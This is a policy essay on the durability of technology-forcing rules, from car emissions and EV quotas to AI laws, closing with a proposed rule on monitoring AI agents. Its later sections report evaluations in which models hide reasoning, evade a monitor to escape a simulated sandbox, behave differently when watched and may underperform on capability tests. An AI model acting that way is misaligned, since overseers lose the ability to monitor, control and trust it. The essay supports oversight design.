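In the table, "gap" means the distance between what a rule required and what companies could do affordably when the government adopted it. The forecast column compares what officials expected with what happened. These ratings are judgments, and some hide variation within a rule. For example, manufacturers could meet much of California's truck quota with electric vans long before they could electrify long-haul tractors.

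| Rule | Gap | Readiness forecast | Legal form | Who paid or noticed | Industry | Organized supporters | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 emission limits | Large | Right about the technology, too early | Statute | Carmakers; buyers through prices | Mostly opposed | Catalyst makers | Postponed, one limit loosened, later met |
| Seat belt interlock | Small | Wrong about drivers | Agency rule | Drivers, at every start | Preferred it to airbags | Almost none | Ended by Congress |
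| Airbags and automatic belts | Medium | Wrong about the test dummy and belt use | Agency rule, later statute | Carmakers; few drivers | Mostly opposed | Insurers | Repealed, restored, kept |
| California's 1990 quota | Large | Wrong about cost, range and demand | State rule with waiver | Carmakers; few buyers | Opposed | Battery developers | Cut by about 95%, raised in 2012 |
| California's 2035 phase-out | Large | First target above sales | State rule with waiver | Carmakers; car buyers | Mostly opposed | Electric vehicle companies | Waiver cancelled |
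| California's truck quota | Large for tractors | First target exceeded | State rule with waiver | Truck makers and buyers | Cooperated, then sued | Electric truck makers | Waiver cancelled |
| Clean Truck Partnership | Large for tractors | Not tested | Contract | Truck makers | Signed, then left | Few | Enforcement blocked for now |
| California's private fleet rule | Large | Some trucks unavailable | State rule without waiver | Fleet owners | Opposed | Few | Repeal approved |
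| California's bus rule | Medium | Unclear | State rule on public purchasing | Transit agencies, with subsidies | Unclear | Unclear | In force |
| US greenhouse gas limits | Medium | Achievable, by the 2016 review | Agency rule | Carmakers; buyers through prices | Split | States, environmental groups | Weakened, tightened, repealed |
| US fuel economy fines | Varied | Some companies fell short | Statute | Companies that fell short | Split | Sellers of credits | Cut to zero |
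| EU 2035 car target | Large | Too early to judge | EU law | Carmakers; car buyers | Mostly opposed | Battery and charging companies | In force, weakening proposed |
| British quota | Large | Met with allowances | Government regulation | Carmakers | Mostly opposed | Charging companies | Eased, under review |
| Canadian quota | Large | First target above sales | Government regulation | Carmakers | Mostly opposed | Electric vehicle groups | Suspended, repeal proposed |
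| China's dual-credit rule | Medium | Sales ahead of target | Government regulation | Lagging companies | Split | BYD, CATL | Tightened |
| EU high-risk AI duties | Unclear | Standards late | EU law | AI companies | Unclear | Civil society groups | Postponed |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Small | Never tested | State statute | Businesses using AI | Mostly opposed | Few | Replaced by a narrower law |
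| Biden's AI order | Small | Not tested | Executive order | A few developers | Unclear | Few | Revoked |
| State frontier AI laws | Small | Too early to judge | State statutes | A few developers | Split | AI safety groups | Kept so far |

### Misjudged readiness

Poor forecasts explain delays better than reversals. In 1990 CARB misjudged the cost, range and appeal of electric cars, but it kept the program and later raised the quota. Manufacturers easily met the first target of California's truck quota, yet Congress cancelled its waiver. Congress also cancelled the waiver for the car phase-out, whose first target was well above sales. The truck makers had only passed an early stage, mostly with light vehicles, so members of Congress could still have expected shortfalls later. In Britain, ministers are considering a cut to the electric car quota, although carmakers are complying by the government's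 own count.

Whether a rule lasted also seems to depend on what officials misjudged. Converters, airbags and interlocks all worked. The first airbag deadline fell because the government lacked a repeatable crash-test dummy, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties largely because the technical standards were late. Both requirements mostly survived the first delay. With the interlock, officials misjudged how people would respond, and Congress abolished the requirement. With the 1990 quota, they misjudged both people and batteries, and CARB cut the quota to a small fraction of its original size. Experts can usually finish a test method within a few years, but agencies can't set a date by which people will accept or buy a product. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the airbag rule later suffered from a mistake about people too, when carmakers chose belts that drivers could detach.

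### Legal form

The legal scholars Levinson and Sachs (2015) describe how politicians try to make victories "stay won". They distinguish formal entrenchment, in which legal procedures make a policy hard to change, from functional entrenchment, in which political or practical consequences make it hard to change.

Formal protection affects how quickly a rule can be reversed, as Biden's AI order and the fuel economy standards illustrate. But a statute is not always safer than an agency rule. Congress used a budget bill to remove the fuel economy fines, as it had in 2017 with the 2010 Affordable Care Act's penalty for going without health insurance. Scheffler (2024) identifies several important parts of that law that Congress or the courts later removed or reduced, some before they took effect. He attributes this partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which the choices that help a law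 pass also make it easier to undo. The health law mainly expanded benefits, but the review clause in California's 1990 quota involved a similar tradeoff.

A statute's protection from reversal also depends on how the parties vote. Schmalensee and Stavins report that more than 90% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans in Congress supported the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments. In 2009, 83% of House Democrats but only 4% of House Republicans voted for a bill to limit greenhouse gases. This division makes it hard to repeal an old environmental statute through ordinary legislation, and equally hard to repair one that an agency or a budget bill has weakened.

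CARB's different treatment of public and private fleets is still the best evidence that legal form matters. But private owners also fought harder, so even this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the waiver.

### Elections and the normal lifespan of a law

Government programs often end or change substantially within their first ten years, whether or not they force technology. The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, about a study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell that traced federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003. By his summary, a program had a 4% to 5% chance of ending or changing substantially in each of its first ten years. At that rate, 34% to 40% of programs would do so within a decade (1 − 0.96¹⁰ and 1 − 0.95¹⁰). Most of these programs spend money instead of regulating companies, so this range is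 only a rough benchmark for technology-forcing rules.

In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied how long significant federal laws last before Congress amends them. Laws written by diverse coalitions were amended sooner than those written by strong, unified ones. Their later work found that laws passed under divided government also lasted less time. These findings cover major laws in general, not regulation alone, and they challenge the common view that a broad coalition protects a law. The 1970 Clean Air Act seems to fit the findings, since a Republican president and a Democratic Congress enacted it and Congress moved its deadlines within four years. But the researchers count a law as changed whether Congress strengthened or weakened it, so the 1990 tightening also counts as instability, even though it restored the nitrogen oxide limit that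 Congress had loosened.

Outright repeal follows a different pattern. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* describes a study of major repeals from 1877 to 2012, covering tax, wartime, monetary and regulatory laws. The study used survival analysis, a statistical method for modeling the time until an event. Repeal was most likely when a unified party took power after a long time in the minority. For the Republicans who won Congress in 1994, a one-standard-deviation increase in unity raised the estimated probability of repeal by 208%, which would turn a 2% chance into about 6%.

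That model gives only a weak reason to expect the reversals of 2025, because Republicans had controlled at least one chamber of Congress for eight of the previous ten years. Congress also used methods that might not appear in a count of repeals, such as cancelling a waiver or setting a fine at zero.

Elections predict the direction of American federal vehicle rules since 2012 almost perfectly. They predict much less in Canada and the EU, where targets fell without a change of party. Meckling and Nahm's comparison of electric car policy in Germany and the United States between 2000 and 2013 offers a partial explanation. Germany negotiated with its carmakers and produced modest but stable support for research. American officials brought competing groups together behind stronger policies, which probably made those policies less stable. The comparison covers only two countries and mostly industrial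 policy, but it fits the later record, in which Europe adjusted its targets while the United States repeatedly replaced its own.

### Who noticed the cost

In *How long do policy changes matter?*, Freitas-Groff reports unusually strong evidence that policies last. He collected more than 800 state policies that American voters had approved or rejected since 1900 by no more than 2.5 percentage points. Because the outcomes of such close votes are nearly random, he could compare the two groups as if in an experiment, a method called regression discontinuity. A century later, just under 80% of the narrowly approved policies were in force, compared with just under 40% of the narrowly rejected ones. The policies covered many subjects, with too few in any one to give a separate estimate for pollution rules.

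Freitas-Groff thinks policies last mainly because people stop paying attention to them. Policies that directly affected many people or had attracted more news coverage before the vote were less likely to last. Some policies that politicians could adjust by degrees, such as taxes, were also less likely to last.

Technology-forcing rules with rising targets have two of these weaknesses. Each new step brings the rule back into the news, and percentage targets are easy to bargain over. The public largely overlooked the catalytic converter but noticed the seat belt interlock. Rules that directly affect the public can still last, however, since Americans eventually accepted seat belt laws.

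### Industry unity and organized supporters

Whether an industry is united against a rule does not reliably predict whether the rule will be reversed. Carmakers united against California's 1990 quota but did not get it repealed. In 2019 they split over greenhouse gas limits, and the Trump administration weakened the limits anyway. A split did more to protect the rule in China, where the companies that gained from it included some of the country's most important manufacturers.

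Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* that lasting reforms break up the old arrangement of agencies and interest groups and change the politics around them. His six case studies include taxes, farm subsidies, airline deregulation and emissions trading. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, describes these as reforms on behalf of the general public, without strong interest groups behind them. Many safety rules fit that description well, but only some of the six cases involve regulation, and case studies do not yield a survival rate. The 1970 limits reorganized fuel supply, engine controls and parts manufacturing, while the early electric car quota left all of these almost unchanged.

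In a related argument, Meckling and colleagues conclude that clean-energy subsidies create companies that later support rules on polluters, or in their words, "Carrots buy sticks." Their 2015 study, described in Grist's *Want a global carbon price?*, looked at 54 countries, states and other jurisdictions that had adopted carbon pricing before 2013. Nearly two-thirds had first required or subsidized renewable energy. But this figure leaves out places that supported renewables and never priced carbon, so it cannot show how often such support leads to carbon pricing. It also concerns whether climate policies are adopted, not whether they last.

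The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, a spending and tax-credit law, was a large test of this idea. Bergquist and Shepherd, in the Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, compared counties that received new clean-energy factories with similar counties that did not, and found no gain for the Democratic presidential candidate in 2024. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) made a similar comparison across presidential, congressional and governors' elections and found no consistent reward or punishment. Congress cut much of the law in 2025.

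Interviews near two Ford battery plants, in Michigan and Kentucky, suggest why new factory jobs may not build support for federal policy. People valued the jobs but mostly credited state governments. Many future workers had not yet moved to the area, while neighbors who disliked the Michigan plant already lived there and voted out three township officials. Elissa Slotkin, who was running for the Senate in Michigan, largely avoided defending the plant. The next year she was the only Democratic senator to vote to cancel the waiver for California's car emissions rules. The Kentucky project predated the 2022 law, so it is weak evidence of whether people were grateful for that law.

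Supporters can also defend a policy by means other than voting, as insurers did when they saved the passive restraint rule by suing. But catalyst makers could not stop Congress from delaying the 1970 limits. Supporters therefore seem to help most when they have a legal right to act or, as in China, when they are as important to the government as the companies that want relief.

### Motive and legal means together

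A reversal seems to need both a powerful group that wants it and a quick legal way to get it. Opponents of the 2035 phase-out used the Congressional Review Act, and opponents of fuel economy fines used a budget bill. Opponents of state AI laws had a strong motive but found no method that worked. California's bus rule survived while the federal government was attacking the state's other vehicle rules, because the state didn't need federal permission for it.

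The California and British cases complicate this account. The Senate created the quick method of cancelling California's waivers by changing its own precedent, so a sufficiently determined majority can make a difficult reversal easy. There is also a risk of calling a method "quick" only after someone has used it. In Britain, ministers have had both the motive and the means to reverse the rule for some time, but so far they have only eased it.

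### Delays that preserve a rule and delays that empty it

Postponing a rule can give companies time to finish the work needed to comply, or it can relieve them of the need to do it. Jordan argues in *The durability–flexibility dialectic* that the EU has handled the tension between lasting and flexible policy by adjusting goals, programs and instruments over time. But keeping the stated goal is not enough if no company is required to help reach it, as would be the case under Canada's proposal.

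Several signs are visible when a government announces a delay, and others appear within a few years.

| What to check | Sign that the delay preserves the rule | Sign that it empties the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Final requirement | It stays the same, like the hydrocarbon limit in 1977 | It falls, like the nitrogen oxide limit in 1977 |
| What counts as compliance | The same products count | Easier products count, like gasoline cars under California's quota |
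| Duties in the meantime | Companies must do part of the work, as with California's 1975 converters | Companies have no interim duty, as in Canada |
| Penalty | It still costs more to ignore the rule than to prepare | It is too small to matter, like the fuel economy fine |
| Products sold during the delay | They must meet the rule later | They stay exempt, like many high-risk AI systems in the EU |
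| Investment | Suppliers keep building and taking orders | Sponsors close projects, as some battery developers' sponsors had by 2000 |

The second sign may not be visible in the headline number. One way to detect it is to compare the least a company could do to comply before and after the change. By that measure, California's 10% quota for 2003 had fallen to less than 0.5%.

Few delays only preserve a rule or only weaken it. CARB's 1996 bargain seemed to preserve its rule until later credits removed most of the requirement. CARB still raised the quota in 2012, so a weakened rule can recover if a government still wants it and has the authority to strengthen it.

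The EU's delay of its high-risk AI duties is also mixed, because lawmakers kept most of the duties but exempted many existing systems. By December 2027 it should be clearer whether the delay mainly gave people time to prepare. Published standards for accuracy and robustness, and companies paying for assessments against them, would suggest that it did. A second postponement, or a rush to launch systems just before the deadline, would suggest the opposite. These signs come from cases whose outcomes were already known, so they need testing on other delays before anyone uses them to make predictions.

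### Limits of the evidence

The table has 19 rows and six possible explanations. Even with only two values per explanation, there would be 64 combinations (2⁶), so most never occur in the table and no statistical method could separate the causes reliably. The rows are also not independent. Most concern vehicles, the same companies appear repeatedly, and a single campaign in Congress ended the waivers for both the car phase-out and the truck quota.

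The causes also occur together. A demanding target raises costs, which unites companies and gives politicians a reason to intervene. A government that strongly supports a rule is likely to write a stricter one, defend it in court and subsidize the industry that benefits, so it is hard to isolate the effect of each choice.

A rule may survive because it requires little. GreenDeal-NET's *A bumpy road* notes that earlier EU benchmarks for zero- and low-emission cars were so low that manufacturers would easily meet them. The state frontier AI laws may last for the same reason, but California's has been in force for only eleven months. The most recent reversals are also unfinished. Courts are still considering the car and truck waivers, the endangerment finding, the 2026 fuel economy rule and the Clean Truck Partnership, and lawmakers or ministers in the EU, Britain and Canada have not made final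 decisions.

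## How to design AI safety rules that survive a change of government

Existing AI safety laws mostly require frontier developers to publish plans and report incidents. A technology-forcing rule would instead require a level of safety that developers cannot yet reach and set a deadline for reaching it. Monitoring is a good candidate for such a rule because companies increasingly use AI models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers often have a second AI system check an agent's actions and written reasoning so they can stop the agent before it does harm.

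A rule on monitoring might take this form, with illustrative figures. Three years after the law passes, a developer may not release a new frontier model, or use it in its own research, unless the model passes a government test with two conditions:

- The developer's monitoring misses at most 1% of the model's harmful attempts.
- It wrongly flags at most one in 1,000 harmless actions.

Without the second condition, a developer could pass with a monitor that flagged everything. Even with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, agents that took 10 million harmless actions a day could set off 10,000 false alarms daily.

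A developer whose monitor missed 45% of harmful attempts could comply with a disclosure duty by publishing that figure, but to meet the performance standard it would have to improve the monitor, make the model easier to monitor or hold the model back. However, disclosure laws are easier to pass and can produce the data lawmakers need to choose a sensible limit. Amodei (2026) writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that safety advocates settled for measures such as transparency laws because AI's most radical effects had not yet appeared. Arbel (2026) adds in *Catalytic Regulation* that AI still has no equivalent of the three-point seat belt, a proven device that a law could require.

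### How close developers are to meeting such a rule

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes three of the experiments:

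- **Hidden reasoning.** Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could manage only six-minute problems.
- **Control over written reasoning.** Researchers told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.
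- **Escape.** Researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed test environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

AISI tested a pre-release version without its safeguards, so the 45% figure does not measure Anthropic's real defenses. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex steps. The figure leaves out the 64% of trials in which the model refused to try. If the model refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, counting those trials would lower the figure to about 16% (0.45 × 0.36). A law with a 1% limit would therefore have to specify how to count refusals, or it would invite the kind of measurement dispute that ended the first airbag deadline.

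Even a clear limit takes many trials to verify. If a monitor caught all of 299 attempts, the developer could be 95% confident that it misses less than 1% of attempts, because a monitor that missed 1% would catch all 299 less than 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495).

That confidence applies only to attempts like those in the test. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI tests cannot certify safety as crash tests do. A car that protects its passengers at 50 kilometers per hour should also protect them at lower speeds, because physics links speed to force. No comparable theory predicts how a model will respond to a new request. If all the dangerous requests in a safety test happened to contain the word "help", a chatbot in a toy might pass by refusing every request that contains that word.

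This is a strong objection to certifying a model's behavior in general. It is weaker against a monitoring rule, because the monitor only has to catch harmful actions, and regulators can keep their tests secret and change them often. But the monitor is usually an AI model too, so it may also pass tests and then fail in new situations. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

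### Who sets the limit and who can postpone it

Congress could write the 1% limit into a statute or leave it to an agency. A statutory limit stays in force until Congress changes it, and the 1970 hydrocarbon limit for cars eventually took effect at its original level despite several delays. But Congress also used a budget bill to remove the fines for violating fuel economy standards. The main objection to statutory numbers for AI is that they may soon be out of date. Congress could reduce this problem by setting only the acceptable miss rate, which does not depend on how models work, and letting an agency update the test.

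An independent panel could measure each year how close developers were to the limit. In 1995, California's battery panel gave regulators good evidence that the 1998 electric car quota was premature. But regulators weakened the quota soon after that report and again after a second panel reported in 2000, so an honest assessment can also help those who want a rule weakened. The people who know most about AI monitoring also work for the companies under review, so the panel should have access to company data and publish results for each developer. Lawmakers could then see whether one company had done what others said they could not.

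A suspension clause protects companies from a deadline that turns out to be impossible. The EPA's 1973 suspension is the best model because carmakers still had to put converters on new cars in California, but there were four more delays by 1977. A suspension clause also weakens the incentive to prepare, and suspending a deadline for the whole industry penalizes any company that has already invested. An AI law could allow each developer one six-month suspension, during which it could not deploy a more capable model. Competitors that were ready could still deploy theirs, which would give developers a reason to prepare early.

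### What starts the duty and what enforces it

The duty could start when a model reaches a certain level of ability instead of on a fixed date. A deadline set before the jump from six-minute to 40-minute problems might have come too late. None of the vehicle rules used a trigger based on danger, but California's two-device rule of the 1960s shows how a trigger can backfire, because it gave carmakers a reason to hide their progress. AI developers could similarly make their models underperform on capability tests. A model might also underperform without its developer's knowledge, since AISI found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them. Setting a latest start date as a backstop would limit what anyone could gain by hiding a model's abilities.

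Congress can abolish fines in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, as it did for fuel economy. A ban on deploying untested models raises no revenue, so opponents would probably need 60 Senate votes to repeal it. The EPA enforces its emission limits this way, by refusing to certify cars that fail. But in 1973 the D.C. Circuit doubted that the agency would use that power to shut down the car industry. A threat to withdraw every frontier model would be equally hard to believe once hospitals and banks depended on them. A ban on only a developer's next model would be more credible, because customers could keep using the current one while the developer lost ground to its competitors.

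### Who else can defend the rule

States can keep enforcing a rule after a federal agency stops. Amodei believes that a federal bill should mainly set a minimum and that "states should be free to go further in most areas" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Suppose a developer sees a 50% chance that federal enforcement will last, and a 60% chance that states would take over if it did not. The chance that someone will enforce the rule is then

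0.5 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.8, or 80%.

A developer that needs 60% certainty to justify its investment would wait if the federal government alone could enforce the rule, but would prepare if states could too. This assumes state penalties would be as costly as federal ones.

California's history supports giving states a role, because the EPA often adopted the state's emission standards nationally. But California needed federal waivers to enforce its own standards, and its loss of waivers shows the danger of relying on federal permission. An AI statute should therefore give states the power to regulate AI directly. Companies could reasonably object to facing different tests for the same model, so states might have to use the federal test for as long as the federal government enforced it.

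Auditors and companies that sell monitoring tools would gain from the rule. Like the insurers in the airbag case, they could best defend it by suing an agency that dropped it, but a lawsuit could not stop Congress from changing the law. Congress could write the law so that licensed auditors, insurers and companies that had passed the test could sue an agency that stopped testing, though they would still have to show that the agency's decision had harmed them.

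Auditors also have reason to please the companies that pay them. The banking law expert Julie Andersen Hill says in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026) that evaluators look much like an internal compliance department when the company chooses them and can ignore their findings. Bank supervisors, by contrast, can order a bank to stop an activity. Hill adds that even they have missed major failures, and that constant supervision can favor large companies that can afford it.

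Governments can also require good monitoring in the AI systems they buy. Limiting its requirements to government purchases protected California's bus rule from preemption. Arbel proposes giving safer companies priority in federal purchasing, along with tax credits for safety research, and argues that these are easier to pass than mandates. Even a rich company can underfund safety research, so it might respond to a subsidy. According to Arbel, OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but the team received only 1% to 2%.

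Companies might relabel ordinary research as safety work to claim such credits, so Arbel proposes having auditors check their claims. The larger problem for durability is that a new president can change federal purchasing without Congress. State contracts would be safer if, unlike California's agreement with truck makers, they had their own penalties and did not depend on a regulation.

### When to adopt the rule and with whose votes

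If a government adopts a rule early in its term, companies have time to invest and courts have time to decide lawsuits before the next election. The California car waiver came late in the term, in December 2024, and Congress cancelled it within six months. But acting early doesn't guarantee that a rule will last. The Biden administration issued its first fuel economy standards in its second year, and the next administration rewrote them. Writing a rule too quickly can also leave it with a poor test.

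Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. President Trump can veto their bills until January 2029, so a strict limit may have to wait for the next president. Government laboratories could use the time to develop a reliable test.

Support from both parties may make repeal less likely, and the 1970 Clean Air Act, which had it, is still in force. But Maltzman and Shipan's findings suggest that such support does not prevent early amendments. Winning broad support may also require weaker duties, as it did with the state frontier AI laws. Legislators who need extra votes would probably do less harm by covering fewer companies than by adding more ways to postpone the limit.

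### One rule under four shocks

Suppose that Congress passes the monitoring rule at the start of a presidential term with these features:

- The statute fixes the two limits, and an agency writes the test by the end of the second year.
- The duty starts when a model reaches a set level of ability, or after three years at the latest.
- A developer that fails can keep its current models on sale but cannot deploy a more capable one.
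- Each developer can get one six-month suspension, on the same condition.
- States can enforce the limits, using the last valid federal test if the agency stops testing.
- Licensed auditors and developers that have passed can sue the agency.

**Late measurement tools.** If two laboratories test the same model in the third year and report miss rates of 0.8% and 4%, a court would probably not let the agency penalize anyone on that evidence. In the EU, late standards led to a delay for the whole industry. Until the test is repeatable, the statute should therefore bar developers from deploying more capable models and require human approval of agents' riskiest actions. Stanovsky and colleagues recommend human approval for high-risk uses anyway. These limits would give developers a reason to want the test finished. But an agency could block more capable models indefinitely by never finishing the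 test, so after a year developers should be able to use one from a licensed outside laboratory.

Appointees of a new president hostile to the rule could not change the 1% limit, but they could write an easier test, approve every model or dismiss the testers. Auditors could challenge a new test that the agency had not justified. They would have more trouble challenging an agency that did nothing, because courts rarely order agencies to enforce the law. The rule would then depend on the states. The agency's deadline also matters, because the new Congress could use the Congressional Review Act to cancel a test issued in the last months of the old administration and bar a similar one.

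Congress can pass a preemption bill that takes away the states' role at any time, whatever it promised in the original law. In the earlier example, the chance of enforcement would fall from 80% to 50%, and the developer would stop preparing. The Senate plan that Stan describes would override state laws but add federal powers. Supporters of the monitoring rule could accept such a trade if preemption applied only while the federal government was testing models and enforcing the limits. A later Congress could remove that condition, but it would have to pass another bill.

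US courts have let lawmakers require technology that does not yet exist, so companies that sue would probably challenge the test used to judge compliance. The agency's best defense would be published evidence that different laboratories get similar results from the test. Developers might also argue that restricting a model violates free speech. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the legal research group LawAI, describes a related dispute over a 1998 copyright law. Courts had already held that computer code could be protected expression, but they still upheld a ban on distributing decryption programs. That precedent helps the government but does not settle the question for AI models. The free speech claim might be stronger against the limit on internal research, so the statute should keep the limit on release in force even if a court strikes down the research limit.

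The design is most robust to a late test or a lawsuit, because the statute can specify in advance what developers must do in the meantime. A hostile administration followed by a preemption bill would be far more dangerous, because together they would remove both sets of enforcers.

### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

AI develops much faster than cars. Carmakers plan a model about five years ahead, while Amodei says US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Postponing a rule by two years might affect one generation of cars but several generations of AI models. Lawmakers also have less time to correct a bad forecast about AI.

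Delaying an AI safety rule may also do more harm than delaying emission limits. When the EPA considered suspending the 1970 limits, the main harm of a needless suspension was another year of smog, whereas an undetected AI failure could be irreversible. In the earlier example, the agency had to be more than 80% sure that companies could comply before it refused a suspension. If wrongly granting a suspension does nine times as much harm as wrongly refusing one, that threshold falls to 10%. But refusing can also do lasting harm. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because it would delay AI's benefits and might let authoritarian states take the lead.

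Only a few companies train frontier models, so regulators can place evaluators inside each one, and holding back a new model would threaten far fewer jobs than stopping car production would have in 1973. But a few companies can coordinate their lobbying more easily, and they hold most of the evidence about what is feasible. The rule would also miss dangerous models from smaller or foreign developers.

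The most important difference from the catalytic converter is that the readiness of AI monitoring can decline. Engineers kept improving the converter, and the chemistry of exhaust did not change in ways that made it stop working. A monitor that works on one AI model may fail on the next. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better can also reason better without writing their reasoning down. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, can make it better at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. OpenAI describes its measures of these abilities as imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

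Extra time helped carmakers prepare, but it could leave AI developers further from the target if they keep building more capable models. A suspension that lets them do so is much riskier than the EPA's was. Regulators would also have to test each new model together with its monitor, because a pass on an earlier model would be weak evidence that the monitor works on the new one. Developers' choices affect how fast their readiness declines, so an interim rule could require them to check how each major change in training affects monitoring.

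### The danger of a rule that lasts too long

A durable rule can also preserve a mistake. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* examines laws that regulate something easy to measure as a proxy for the actual danger. In 1991, the US government restricted exports of computers above 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that officials had raised the limit to 85,000 million by 2000. By then, people could outperform most supercomputers by linking many unrestricted computers, but the government kept using the same measure until 2006.

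According to the article, AI laws based on computing power, such as the 10²⁶-operation threshold, could fail in the same way. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so models below the threshold become more dangerous. Computing also gets cheaper, so the threshold covers a growing number of ordinary models.

Some rules should be reversed quickly. In 2011 Nevada passed the first US law on driverless cars, but the law defined them so broadly that it covered cars with automatic collision avoidance. Legislators had to repeal and replace the law to avoid effectively banning most new models.

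A monitoring rule could go wrong in a similar way. If Congress required developers to monitor models' written reasoning, it might tie them to a method that was becoming less useful and discourage research into a better one. A limit on missed attempts would let developers choose how to monitor, but they would still have to monitor even if researchers found a better safeguard.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends stating the rule's purpose in the law, reviewing the rule regularly and letting agencies update it quickly. It acknowledges that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work, and that agencies often treat reviews as a formality. Fast updates have a better precedent. After Nvidia redesigned its chips to stay within the October 2022 export limits, the Commerce Department announced new limits a year later and put them into effect within a week.

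A hostile administration could use the same speed to weaken a rule. Congress could let the agency change the test quickly, but add two requirements for any change that makes the test easier to pass. The agency would first have to explain the change publicly and check that the revised test still detects the monitoring failures that earlier tests found. This would delay some justified corrections. The delay is probably worth accepting for a test that determines whether companies may deploy dangerous models, but less so for minor paperwork. These requirements should not stop an elected Congress from repealing a rule that has failed.

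### Amodei's proposals and the case for resilience

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down so that work on risks could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed in November with an outline for US legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes its five principles:

- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they started training it or using it internally.
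- Government or licensed outside testers would examine models and could block both release and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside companies with access similar to that of employees.
- Developers would wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Developers could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

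The last principle is the closest to technology forcing, and the capability trigger in the monitoring rule works similarly. The waiting period, which Amodei would set at 60 to 90 days, would give testers time but requires no invention, since a developer could wait it out without improving anything. The power to block models partly answers Hill's criticism of Amodei's September plan, under which evaluators could only investigate and report.

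Anthropic has adopted some of these ideas voluntarily. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that it has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. These steps show that a leading company can accept some delay, but they are weak evidence that the delay would last, because Amodei calls them experiments and Anthropic can end them at any time.

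Critics disagree about what is wrong with the plan. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that 14 days is hopelessly short. The waits would total only 84 days over the six further generations of models he imagines. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of a company that is winning the race. Amodei is asking for a law that would bind his own company, but legislators should still check whether the law's details favor Anthropic.

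In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how quickly people and organizations change than on what models can do. They therefore want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defense. They accept that slowing AI can buy time, but criticize people who want to preserve existing arrangements for their own sake. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so rules that cover only a few developers could never be enough.

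The two sides differ most over how soon AI could take over AI research. Kapoor and colleagues point to a test in which expert reviewers rejected research papers produced by frontier agents. They see a growing gap between AI's results on tasks that are easy to check and its results on open-ended ones. But Anthropic said in the autumn of 2026 that its models had crossed the threshold it had set for dramatically speeding up its research. Both can be true, because AI could greatly accelerate research by writing code and running experiments before it can write a good paper on its own. That acceleration is enough to make delaying a safety rule harmful, even if full automation is years away.

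Investment in resilience, such as securing hospital software against AI-enabled attacks, would be useful whichever side is right about the pace of AI progress. Governments could begin at once because this work does not depend on a reliable test of frontier models. It would also benefit many hospitals and local governments, which might then defend the funding. But legislators can cut that funding in any budget, and better defenses do not stop a developer from deploying a model that it cannot monitor.
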